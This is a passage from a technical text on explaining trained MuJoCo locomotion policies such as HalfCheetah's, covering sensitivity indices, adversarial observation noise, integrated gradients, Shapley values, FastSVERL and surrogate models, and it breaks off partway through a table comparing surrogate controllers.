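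The difference between first-order and total indices matters most for a product. Let a = s₁·s₂, where the two features are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. A controller might contain such a term if the right correction for a tilt depended on which way a leg was pointing. For any fixed s₁, the average of a over s₂ is s₁ × 0 = 0, so by symmetry both first-order indices are 0. For a fixed s₂, the variance of a is s₂², which averages 1. The total variance of a is also 1, so both total indices are 1. They add up to 2 because all the variance comes from the interaction between the features, and each total index includes it.

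The usual way to estimate the indices for a network is as follows.

1. Draw two tables, A and B, each with N rows of made-up states, sampling every feature independently from its own distribution.
2. For each feature j, copy A and replace column j with column j from B. Call the result Aⱼ.
3. Run the policy on every row of A, B and the 17 mixed tables.
4. Estimate Sⱼ as the average of a(B) × [a(Aⱼ) − a(A)], divided by the variance of a.
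5. Estimate Tⱼ as half the average of [a(A) − a(Aⱼ)]², divided by the variance of a.

The last formula amounts to a perturbation test, because it replaces one feature with an independent draw and squares the change in torque. With N = 10,000, the procedure takes 190,000 runs of the network. Panin notes that simulation methods like this are impractical when each run of a model takes a lot of computation, in which case analysts fit a faster approximation and analyse that instead. A policy with 70,000 parameters runs so quickly that there is little reason to add the error of an approximation.

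The main difficulty is that the division of variance assumes independent features. In the earlier example, the policy is a = s₁, and s₁ and s₂ are equal in every visited state. Over those states, s₂ has a first-order index of 1, although the network ignores it, and s₁ has a total index of 0, because nothing varies once s₂ is fixed. Sampling the features independently gives the correct indices, 1 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, but for HalfCheetah nearly every sampled state would be one that the gait never produces. Computing indices for groups of features, such as all those of one leg, preserves the relations within each group but not the timing between the legs.

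*Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to correct coarse simulations of two-dimensional turbulence, a simplified model of the atmosphere and oceans, and applies sensitivity analysis to it. The policy's inputs describe how the strength of the swirling motion is spread over 15 to 127 length scales, depending on the case. Its output is a coefficient that controls how strongly the unresolved small eddies damp or feed the flow. In all four test cases, first-order and total indices were highest for the largest scales, followed by the smallest resolved scales, while the middle scales had little effect. This makes physical sense, as the large scales hold more than 90 per cent of the flow's kinetic energy. But neighbouring scales in a turbulent flow are unlikely to vary independently, so the exact division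 of influence among them is less trustworthy than the broad pattern.

An earlier version of the policy had five more inputs, which described the flow near each point. Guan and colleagues concluded from these inputs' near-zero first-order indices that the policy did not depend on them, and removed them. As the product example shows, that conclusion needs total indices. The decision to remove the inputs has better support, because policies trained with and without them reproduced the flow's statistics about equally well. This is evidence that the task does not require the inputs, but it does not show whether the original network used them.

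### From one action to a whole episode

Much of what is known about how MuJoCo policies respond to altered inputs comes from research on adversarial noise, which aims to make policies robust rather than to explain them. At every step, the experimenter shifts each number in the observation by up to a fixed amount, ε, without altering the simulated body. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) apply this limit to normalised features, so an ε of 0.05 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

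The Jacobian shows why well-chosen noise is much stronger than random noise. For small ε, the largest possible change in torque i is

ε × ( |Jᵢ₁| + |Jᵢ₂| + … + |Jᵢ,₁₇| )

and the experimenter achieves it by shifting every feature in whichever direction pushes the torque the same way. If all 17 derivatives are the same size, this change is about seven times the typical effect of random noise within the same limits, because random shifts mostly cancel. Altering only some of the features can be enough. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for this kind of research, attacks that use the Jacobian to select a few features can significantly affect a policy's decisions.

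Zhang and colleagues searched at each step for the noise that changed the action most. They compared it with noise of the same maximum size chosen to lower the return, using a separately trained estimate of the return each action would lead to. A PPO policy for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, scored 4,620 without noise. With the noise that changed its actions most, it scored 4,469, a loss of 3 per cent. With the noise chosen to lower the return, it scored 914, a loss of 80 per cent, so the size of the change in action was a very poor guide to the damage.

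In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to choose the noise. The adversary is rewarded when the policy loses reward, so it can learn to plan ahead. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on newly trained policies, including ones trained with SAC. The returns below are for HalfCheetah with ε = 0.15.

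| Policy and year of study | No noise | Random noise | Noise that changes the action most | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2021 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| PPO with a smoothness penalty, 2021 | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,028 |
| PPO, 2025 | 5,917 | 5,674 | 3,821 | −128 |
| SAC, 2025 | 10,985 | 6,411 | 3,288 | −51 |

The 2025 figures in the last column are the lowest from four learned adversaries. The policies come from different implementations, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Every policy without the smoothness penalty lost far more return to the learned adversary than to the noise that changed its actions most, and the 2021 PPO policy ran backwards. The pattern also depends on the robot's body. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, with an ε of 0.075, Nakanishi and colleagues found that the worst noise reduced their SAC policy's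 return by only 7 per cent but their PPO policy's by 71 per cent.

Timing is part of the explanation. As Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, put it, perturbations "cascade through trajectories and compound over time". A one-dimensional example shows by how much. Let x be the body's deviation from its normal gait, and suppose that each step keeps a fraction ρ of the old deviation and adds an error u from the falsified observation:

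xₜ₊₁ = ρ·xₜ + uₜ

If the error always has the same sign, the deviation grows towards u/(1 − ρ), but if the sign alternates, the deviation settles at a size of u/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.99, these are 100u and about 0.5u. The action changes by the same amount at every step in both cases, but the effect on the body differs by a factor of about 200. The policy's Jacobian contains no information about ρ, which also depends on the physics.

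The effect of noise also depends on the agent's state when it occurs. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent on a narrow bridge, where a false observation is fatal, although the agent could recover from almost any such error on open ground. For a running robot, the moment when a foot lands may be similarly critical, but derivatives averaged over the stride would not reveal this.

Theory does guarantee a link in one direction, since a policy whose actions barely change cannot lose much return. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2020. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected its constant and replaced the worst state with an average over visited states:

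loss of discounted return ≤ 2·R / (1 − γ)² × average D

R is the largest possible size of a single reward. D measures how far the worst-case noise shifts the policy's distribution over actions, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000·R times the average D. But two discounted returns can never differ by more than 200·R, so the bound is informative only if the average D is below 0.01. The bound justifies penalising sensitivity during training, but it is far too loose to predict how much return a policy will lose from a measured sensitivity.

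Andam and colleagues also derive a bound whose main term is how much worse the altered actions are, on average, than the policy's usual choices. A further term allows for the body drifting into other states. The bound fits the Walker2d result, where large changes in the action did little harm except in certain directions.

A policy can be fragile even if its network is perfectly smooth. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues includes an agent that moves around a small grid using an exact table of the best moves, with no neural network. An adversary can make it walk into a trap repeatedly by reporting a neighbouring square instead of the agent's true position. The weakness lies in the policy's route, so measuring a network's slopes would not reveal it.

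Smoothness still helps explanation somewhat, because derivatives in a smooth network remain accurate over a wider range of inputs. The HalfCheetah policy with the smoothness penalty ran at half the speed of the ordinary one, but in the 2020 experiments the same kind of penalty raised the return on Humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624. In either case the penalty produces a different policy, so an explanation of the smooth policy does not apply to the one it replaced.

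Tools from this research can also help explain a policy without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation, which computes limits that a network's output cannot exceed for any input within a given range. An analyst could vary only the front foot's angle within a set range and prove that, in this state, no angle in that range changes the back thigh's torque by more than, say, 0.1. Sampling cannot give this guarantee, although the computed limits may be much wider than the true ones. The proof would cover only one state and one action. To learn how a false reading affects the run, the experimenter has to leave it in place while the body moves.

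## Dividing an action among its inputs: integrated gradients and Shapley values

An attribution divides the torque that the policy issued among the features, whereas a sensitivity describes how the torque would change if a feature changed. For example, an attribution might divide a torque of 0.8 at HalfCheetah's back thigh into 0.5 for the thigh's angle, 0.4 for its angular velocity and −0.1 for everything else. These credits are easy to read because they are in units of torque and add up to a known total. But countless other divisions add up to the same total, and a bar chart of the credits doesn't show the assumptions used to choose among them.

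### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called integrated gradients. It compares the state s with a baseline s′, a reference state that the analyst chooses. All the features move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values, and the method averages each derivative along the way. The credit for feature j is

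IGⱼ = (sⱼ − s′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂a/∂sⱼ ( s′ + α(s − s′) ) dα

The credits always add up to a(s) − a(s′), the difference between the torque in this state and the torque at the baseline, a property called completeness. For example, the torque a = tanh(5s) is saturated at s = 1, where its derivative is only 0.0009. With a baseline of 0, s still gets a credit of 0.9999, because the line from 0 to 1 crosses the steep part of the curve.

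A program approximates the integral by averaging the derivatives at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. With 50 points, explaining HalfCheetah's six torques takes 300 backward passes per state, which is little computation for a network of this size. By completeness, the credits should add up to the difference between the two torques. If they do not, the program needs more points.

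Integrated gradients also solve the problem of units. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which leaves the credits unchanged. Likewise, recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians shrinks the derivative but enlarges sⱼ − s′ⱼ by the same factor. The method does not solve the problem of well-regulated quantities, because a feature that stays close to its baseline still gets little credit.

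*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) applied the method at every time step to policies for the A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a small dog. The paper calls the inputs identified this way "truly relevant" and notes that two networks with identical outputs would receive identical credits. This is an advantage because it rules out artefacts of a network's internal wiring. But the credits still depend on the baseline, and it is not obvious which baseline to choose for a walking robot.

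### What to compare the action with

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an "uninformative reference input", such as a black image, to which the model gives a score near zero. Running tasks have no equivalent input. When all of HalfCheetah's features are zero, it is standing still in roughly its starting posture, which is an informative state. If the software normalises observations before they reach the network, an all-zero input instead represents the average of the states seen in training.

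The choice of baseline can change the credit greatly. For a = tanh(5s) at s = 1, a baseline of 0 gives a credit of 0.9999, a baseline of −1 gives 1.9998, and a baseline of 0.9 gives less than 0.0002. All three are correct answers to different questions. If s was 0.9 a moment ago, the last credit is the change in torque since then, which is almost zero.

The body may never pass through the average visited state, which seems like a neutral baseline. Suppose a joint's angle follows sin(ωt) and its velocity follows ω·cos(ωt). Plotted against each other, the two trace an ellipse centred on their average, where the joint is motionless in the middle of its swing. The straight line from this average to the current state runs inside the ellipse, so integrated gradients averages derivatives over states that the gait never reaches.

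A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero credit, however steeply the torque depends on it. If the baseline is the average state, a swinging joint passes through its baseline angle twice in every stride, and zero credit at those moments means only that the angle is average. Averaging the credits over many baselines, such as a sample of visited states, makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the credits still describe departures from typical running.

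### Shapley values

The other main approach, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share what they earn together. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote, but none can alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, in random order, each has a one-in-three chance of creating the majority. Each party's Shapley value is therefore 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

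For a policy, the features are the players and the torque is the outcome. Let v(C) be the torque when only the features in the subset C are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in torque when feature j becomes known in addition to C. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in C come before j in a random order.

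Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the torque with all features known minus the torque with none known.
- **Linearity:** if one torque is a weighted sum of two others, so are its credits.
- **Symmetry:** two features get equal credit if adding either one to any subset of the other features has the same effect.
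- **Nullity:** a feature gets no credit if adding it to any subset makes no difference.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Giving every feature an equal share of the total satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it also gives credit to features that do nothing. Nullity is central to the dispute about correlated features.

Integrated gradients have their own axioms, most of which closely resemble these. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their method was the only one of its kind that treated interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

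Axioms cannot determine which of the two methods to use. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which a ReLU network can compute exactly as s₁ − ReLU(s₁ − s₂). Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the state is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, s₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. A Shapley calculation that sets hidden features to the same baseline moves one feature at a time. The output stays at 0 until both features have moved, so the feature that moves second gets the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

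### The action when some features are hidden

A trained network that takes 17 numbers as input has no output for a partial state, so an analyst who hides five of them must decide how to compute an output without them. That decision is part of the characteristic function, v. The axioms determine a unique division only once v is chosen.

In their version for continuous actions, Beechey and colleagues divide the policy's expected action, μ(s), which is the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed spread. They define the characteristic function as

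v(C) = E[ μ(S) | S_C = s_C ]

When only the features in C are known, one option is to average the policy's action over all visited states that match the current state on those features. Of all the rules that use only the features in C, this average comes closest to the original policy's mean action, as measured by squared error. An alternative keeps the known features fixed and fills in the hidden ones from randomly chosen visited states, whether or not the combination makes sense.

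A policy with two features shows how much this choice matters. Ignoring torque limits, let the torque be a = 2·s₁, so the policy does not use s₂. Over the visited states, both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. In the state (1, 1), the torque is 2.

| How to fill in hidden features | Neither known | Only s₁ known | Only s₂ known | Both known | Credit for s₁ | Credit for s₂ |
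|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the known ones | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditionally on the known ones | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The only disagreement is about the torque when s₂ alone is known. If s₁ is drawn independently, its average is 0 and so is the torque. But in visited states where s₂ is 1, the average of s₁ is 0.8, which makes the expected torque 1.6. The conditional credits are then

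φ₁ = ½ [ (2 − 0) + (2 − 1.6) ] = 1.2
φ₂ = ½ [ (1.6 − 0) + (2 − 2) ] = 0.8

The policy never reads s₂, yet s₂ receives 40 per cent of the credit. This does not violate nullity, because learning s₂ changes the expected torque when s₁ is hidden. In the state (0, 1) the torque is 0, but the conditional credits are −0.8 for s₁ and +0.8 for s₂. An observer who saw only s₂ would expect a torque of 1.6, and learning s₁ lowers that expectation to 0.

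### Choosing between the two answers

Independent replacement describes what the function computes. Its credits of 2 and 0 correctly imply that disconnecting the second sensor would leave the torque at 2. Someone who used the conditional credits to decide which sensor needed a backup would waste money on the second one. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also give 2 and 0.

Conditional replacement measures how informative each input is about the action. If the first sensor's recording is lost, an engineer can still estimate the torque from the second, with a best estimate of 1.6. A credit of 0 for s₂ would hide this. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fit readable models to policies for Atari games and Box2D physics tasks. They also use the conditional definition, warning that naive masking can create states unlike any in the data.

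That warning is the main objection to independent replacement, and a small example shows that it is serious. Suppose two features are always equal, and are 1 half the time and −1 the other half. The policy is

a = 0.2·s₁ + 0.4·max(0, s₁ − s₂)

The second term is zero in every visited state, so the policy behaves exactly like a = 0.2·s₁ in those states. In the state (1, 1), the torque is 0.2. Independent replacement sometimes tests the combination (1, −1), where the second term is active and the torque is 1. It therefore gives s₁ a credit of 0.4 and s₂ a credit of −0.2. These credits reflect the network's formula, but the formula's second term has no effect on the running. Conditional replacement gives each input a credit of 0.1.

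Beechey and colleagues offer another, weaker argument for conditioning. They consider independent replacement's guarantee of zero credit for an unused feature less valuable than it sounds, because trained networks tend to use every input at least slightly. But if the policy in the correlated example is a = 2·s₁ + 0.01·s₂, independent replacement gives s₂ a credit of 0.01, while conditioning gives it about 0.81. Neither figure is zero, but the first is much more useful to an analyst who wants to know whether the network relies on the second sensor.

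Conditioning, like any method that relies on visited states alone, cannot distinguish between policies that behave identically in those states. As the correlation between s₁ and s₂ approaches 1, the conditional credit for each input approaches 1 under both a = 2·s₁ and a = 2·s₂. Independent replacement is therefore still better for claims about which sensors a network reads, provided the analyst checks how far the artificial states lie from the gait.

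Users often don't notice that the decision is built into their software. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues pointed out that the widely used SHAP package implemented only methods that treat features as independent, so earlier studies that applied it to policies had implicitly assumed independence.

### The cost of the calculation

Shapley values can be computed exactly for the simplest MuJoCo bodies, despite their reputation for being impossible to compute exactly. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, but Swimmer's 8 features have only 256 subsets and HalfCheetah's 17 have 131,072. One run of the network gives all the torques. If an analyst fills in the features outside each subset from 100 recorded states, HalfCheetah needs about 13 million runs per explained state. These runs involve roughly a trillion multiplications, which take a modern graphics processor about a second.

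Conditional averages are much harder to calculate. Here v(C) is the policy's average torque over visited states that share the known values, but in a continuous state space two recorded states almost never share even one value exactly. If a program requires exact matches, it finds only the state being explained, so v(C) equals the actual torque for every subset except the empty one. Whichever feature comes first in a random order then gets all the credit, and since each is equally likely to come first, every feature receives exactly 1/17 of it. An analyst could mistake this artefact for evidence that the policy uses all its sensors equally.

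Allowing approximate matches solves this problem but requires deciding how close a match must be. Assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution gives simple formulas, as in the example with correlation 0.8, but it suits a gait badly. Over a full swing, the angle sin(ωt) and the velocity ω·cos(ωt) have zero correlation, so a normal model would treat them as independent, even though the angle determines the velocity up to its sign.

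Even with perfect conditional averages, Shapley values would reveal little about how a network produces a very regular gait. Suppose the stride repeats exactly and any two features are enough to identify the current point in it. Then, for a state with 17 features, the credits of two features differ by only a sixteenth of the difference between the torques predicted from each feature alone. The credits are nearly equal because the features are nearly interchangeable as sources of information, regardless of how the network uses them.

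### FastSVERL

The most developed attempt to learn these averages is FastSVERL, the method that Beechey and Şimşek introduced to make Shapley explanations practical for larger problems. It trains two neural networks. The first, the characteristic model, receives a state in which a value outside the normal range marks each hidden feature, and learns to predict the policy's output. The second, the Shapley model, receives a full state and outputs the credits directly. Beechey and Şimşek used action probabilities, but with a torque in their place, the two losses are

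characteristic model: average of [ a(s) − v̂(s, C) ]²
Shapley model: average of [ v̂(s, C) − v̂(s, ∅) − Σ φ̂ⱼ(s) ]²

where v̂ is the first network's prediction, φ̂ⱼ is the second network's credit for feature j, and the sum covers the features in C. The averages run over visited states and random subsets. For the Shapley model, the sampling favours subsets that contain very few features or nearly all of them.

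The first loss cannot reach zero, because states with different torques can look identical once some features are hidden. The best prediction is then the average torque over those states, which is the conditional average the method uses. The second loss pushes the credits of the features in each subset to add up to the effect of knowing that subset. After training, the method spreads any discrepancy in the total equally over the features.

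This works in the example with correlation 0.8. With two features, the Shapley model trains only on the subsets {s₁} and {s₂}, whose effects are 2 and 1.6, so it learns those numbers as credits. They add up to 3.6, which exceeds the correct total of 2 by 1.6. Subtracting half the excess, 0.8, from each credit gives 1.2 and 0.8, as before.

Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL on agents trained with DQN, an algorithm for discrete actions. Their main test was a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact answers. The networks for behaviour and for outcomes all reached a mean squared error below 0.01. At exactly 0.01, a typical credit would be off by 0.1, so the threshold is not especially strict for action probabilities. Errors in the characteristic model carried over into the Shapley model. They could still check explanations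 of behaviour and of predictions in a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states.

The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training on it converged reliably, with a final loss of about 0.002 for the Shapley model of behaviour. As Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge, this loss does not measure accuracy, because the Shapley model learns from the characteristic model's estimates and would reproduce any errors in them.

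They also trained on grids with different numbers of dimensions and found that the amount of training needed grew with the number of states but barely changed with the number of features. This is inconvenient for HalfCheetah, which has few features but infinitely many states. None of their experiments used continuous torques, although they expect the method to adapt readily to continuous actions.

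One of their improvements does not transfer directly to MuJoCo. They found that they could replace the characteristic model with the policy's output in a single randomly chosen state that matched the known features. This halved the training time and avoided the carried-over errors. But it requires exact matches in stored data, and in HalfCheetah exact matching again gives 1/17 for every feature.

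For HalfCheetah, it may be better to drop the second network instead. A program can evaluate the characteristic model on all 131,072 subsets and apply the Shapley formula exactly, so any remaining error comes from the first network. An analyst can compare characteristic models by their squared error on new rollouts, since a lower error means a closer fit to the true conditional averages. But the lowest possible error is unknown, so the analyst cannot tell how close the best model is to those averages.

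Even a perfectly trained FastSVERL would give the same explanation for any two policies with identical rollouts, which is a basic limitation of conditioning.

### Credit for the return

The same formula can divide the expected return instead of a torque. The 2025 framework hides features only in the state being explained, so in HalfCheetah it hides them for a single step.

By the efficiency axiom, the credits then add up to the return of the normal run minus the return when every feature is hidden for one step, during which the body receives the average torques of the whole gait. A policy with a return of 10,000 earns about 10 per step, so even if that step eliminated all reward for ten steps, the features would share a total of only about 100, or 1 per cent of the return. Hiding a single feature usually lowers the return far less, because the point in the stride can usually be inferred from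 the other 16, which keeps the conditional average torque close to the original.

Even small credits are meaningful. The simulator and the mean policy are both deterministic, so an experimenter can run two copies from the same state and measure even a tiny difference in return exactly. A large credit identifies a moment when one badly informed action does lasting damage, for instance by making the body fall on its back. But a credit near zero shows only that the body recovers from a single mistake. The policy might still fail without the sensor, since small errors that recur at every step can build up.

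The 2023 version, which hides features in every state, comes closer to showing that, but it requires measuring the return of a separate policy for each subset of features, where the policy receives only those features. Running one episode per subset for HalfCheetah would take 131 million simulated steps. This is feasible, but the result would also depend on how well the characteristic function works in the unfamiliar states that those policies reach.

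### Six torques and a whole gait

Each torque needs its own division, so one HalfCheetah state has 102 credits. Bezold and colleagues instead used SHAP to explain the sum of their air-compressor policy's outputs, which has some physical meaning because the compressors all feed the same tank. In HalfCheetah, if a feature adds 0.5 to the back thigh's torque and subtracts 0.5 from the front thigh's, its credit for the sum of the torques is zero, although it affects both torques. Because of linearity, separate credits can be added up later to get the credit for the sum, but they can't be recovered from it.

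Bezold and colleagues calculated credits for 120 randomly generated test states and filled in hidden features from 1,024 other randomly generated states. The credits for each test state therefore add up to the difference between the policy's output for that state and its average output over artificial states. For HalfCheetah, using random postures as the background would mean comparing each torque with the network's response to a body that is mostly not running. Recorded states make a more natural background, though replacing features independently will still combine them in unnatural ways.

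With conditional replacement, each feature's credit always averages to zero over the visited states, so this average cannot summarise a whole gait. Beechey and colleagues proved that the average is zero for action probabilities, and the same reasoning applies to torques. For any subset of known features, the conditional average torque, averaged again over all visited states, is the overall average torque. Adding a feature to the subset therefore changes nothing on average, so the feature's credit averages to zero. With independent replacement, the credits also average to zero for any linear policy.

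Analysts usually report the average absolute credit instead, as Bezold and colleagues did. This avoids the cancellation but discards the direction of each effect and can exaggerate a feature's influence. For example, if a policy outputs the torque a = s₁ − s₂, and the two features are always equal in a gait where they follow a sine wave between −1 and 1, the torque is always zero. Independent replacement still gives credits of s₁ and −s₂, each with an average absolute size of about 0.64, so the two features could rank highest even though together they produce no torque.

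Averaging also hides timing. If a stride lasts eight time steps, a feature with a credit of 0.8 at one step and zero at the others has the same average as a feature with a credit of 0.1 throughout. The first might control the landing of a foot, while the second might be a constant background influence. Bezold and colleagues also computed credits at each time step while they swept the pressure and demand through artificial sequences, which preserves the timing. For a running body, the equivalent is to plot each torque's credits, with their signs, against the point in the stride.

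## Fitting a simpler model to the policy: linear maps, trees and programs

Each attribution explains a single action, so finding out what HalfCheetah's policy does in general requires piecing together thousands of them. A surrogate describes the policy's general behavior directly. It is a simpler model, such as a short list of if–then rules, that an analyst fits to the policy's actions. Unlike an attribution, it can also control the body in the policy's place. Many surrogates that predict the policy's actions fairly well fail as soon as they are given control. Those that succeed may still follow a different rule from the policy's, because very different rules can move a body equally well.

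### Collecting the data

The full procedure has six steps.

1. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the policy's action. For a PPO policy, use the clipped torque.
3. Fit the surrogate to these pairs, usually by minimising the squared error.
4. Let the surrogate drive the body, and record the states it reaches.
5. Run the original network on those states to find out what it would have done, and add the new pairs to the data.
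6. Refit the surrogate to all the data, then repeat from step 4.

Stopping after step 3 is called behaviour cloning. The whole loop is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced it for programs that learn from an expert. In that version, the expert can take some of the actions in early rounds, because a poor first imitator visits many states that later ones will avoid.

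Cloning is fragile because the surrogate's errors change the states it reaches. A slightly wrong torque moves the body off its usual gait, into states that are rare in the recording, where the next error is likely to be larger. Ross and colleagues bounded this effect for tasks where each action is simply right or wrong and each step adds a penalty of at most 1. If a clone errs in a fraction ε of the expert's states, its extra penalty over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With DAgger, the extra penalty is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states that the imitators themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to later penalties if the expert then takes over. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 1,000 for cloning, which is the maximum penalty at every step, and about u for DAgger. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a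 few steps, u is small.

These bounds are of little use for torques, because a surrogate's torque almost never equals the policy's exactly, so every action counts as wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that cloning can do much worse when actions are continuous. They constructed systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the length of the task. This result covers linear maps but not trees, whose output jumps. However, if the body may be unstable, a further theorem applies to every method that learns only from recordings of the expert.

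These are worst-case results and do not predict what will happen on HalfCheetah. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that cloning works when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, but data from a steady gait are not.

An analyst with a copy of the policy network can label any state with little computation, which makes DAgger much easier to use than it is with a human expert. A simpler option is to add random noise to the torques while the policy runs and label the resulting states with the policy's noise-free actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) found that on HalfCheetah, enough of this noise worked about as well as more advanced iterative methods. On Humanoid, DAgger could do worse than plain noise, partly because the imitator's own runs were poor.

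The extra states can make the tree a less faithful explanation of the policy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, point out that DAgger adds states that the original policy might never encounter, and that these can still affect the tree's structure. A tree limited to 32 different actions may use ten of them for stumbles that the real policy never makes. Such a tree runs better than a clone but describes the normal gait less precisely. However, the extra states can also separate features that always vary together in the gait, which recordings of the policy alone cannot do.

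Li and colleagues instead keep the original policy's recordings but change what the tree is fitted to minimise. Each possible action in a state carries a penalty equal to the return it is expected to lose, so the fitting gives priority to avoiding the mistakes that lose the most return. This is sensible if the aim is a good controller, but where several actions are equally good, the penalty does not favour the one the policy chooses. The tree therefore explains what matters for the return rather than what the policy does. Li and colleagues found that small trees needed an additional penalty for disagreeing with the policy.

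### What each kind of surrogate shows

**Linear maps** are the simplest choice. For HalfCheetah, a linear map consists of six weighted sums of 17 features, with 102 weights and six constants in total. A reader can see the direction and strength of each feature's effect, but these are the same in every state. A linear map can represent a policy that extends a leg in the air and bends it after landing only if some weighted sum of the features changes sign at the right moment.

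**Decision trees** divide the states into regions and give each region a constant action. The standard fitting algorithm, CART, tries every feature and threshold, picks the split that most reduces the error, and then repeats this within each resulting region. A reader can trace any action to a short chain of conditions, such as "the back thigh's angle is below 0.2 and the body's forward velocity is above 8". An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundaries are parallel to the axes. This suits locomotion badly, because the right correction usually depends on an angle and its rate of change together. If a policy pushes when θ + 0.1v is positive, the tree needs many axis-parallel splits to approximate that sloping boundary.

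Oblique trees can test combinations of features, so they need only one split for a boundary that depends on several features at once, but each condition is harder to picture. Some versions allow only very limited combinations, such as the difference between two features. That test makes sense for a video game, where it might compare the height of a ball with the height of a paddle. In HalfCheetah it might subtract a velocity in radians per second from an angle in radians, and the meaning of the test would then depend on the units.

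**Linear model trees** have a separate linear map in each region instead of a constant action. Before the final tanh, a ReLU network is exactly linear wherever the same hidden units are active, so a model tree with enough regions can approximate it as closely as the analyst likes. The weights in each region are roughly the policy's average derivatives there, so a reader can see how the policy's sensitivities change between situations. But a model tree for HalfCheetah with 32 regions contains 3,456 weights and constants, so it is best for explaining one action at a time, which requires only the weights for the current region. A single tree for all six torques preserves the coordination between joints better than six separate trees do.

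**Additive models** sum a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with terms for pairs of features. A reader can plot each curve and see, for example, that a torque rises with the foot's height and then levels off.

**Symbolic formulas** come from a search over combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and tanh. A short, accurate formula would be the best explanation, because a reader could differentiate it, find where it saturates and combine it with the equations of motion. But the search is slow, and the formulas may be long or inaccurate.

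Which of these is easiest to understand depends on whether the reader wants to work out one action or read the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues (2025) rewrote every surrogate as plain, step-by-step Python code, then used its running time as a proxy for the effort of the first task and its size in bytes for the second. The two measures can rank surrogates differently. For HalfCheetah, a balanced tree with 32 leaves needs only five comparisons to produce all six torques, whereas a linear map needs 102 multiplications. But the whole tree contains 31 tests and 192 torque values, while the linear map contains only 108 numbers.

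### A close fit can still fall over

The usual measure of action fidelity for continuous actions is

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

where a is the policy's action in a given state, â is the surrogate's action and ā is the policy's average action. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always outputs the average action scores 0. Larger errors give negative scores.

A very simple body shows what R² leaves out. Let x be its deviation from balance, and let each step follow

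x′ = 1.1x + u

where x′ is the next deviation and u is the action. Without any action, the deviation grows by 10 per cent per step. The policy is u = −0.2x, which gives x′ = 0.9x, so the body settles.

Now take two surrogates, u = −0.09x and u = −0.31x. Both are wrong by 0.11x, in opposite directions, so on any set of states centred on zero they have the same score:

R² = 1 − (0.11/0.2)² ≈ 0.70

A third surrogate is a tree with a single split, which outputs −0.1 when x is positive and +0.1 otherwise. These are the best constants for states spread evenly between −1 and 1, and give an R² of 0.75. The table shows what happens when the body starts at x = 0.5 and each rule controls it on its own.

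| Rule | R² | Next deviation | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
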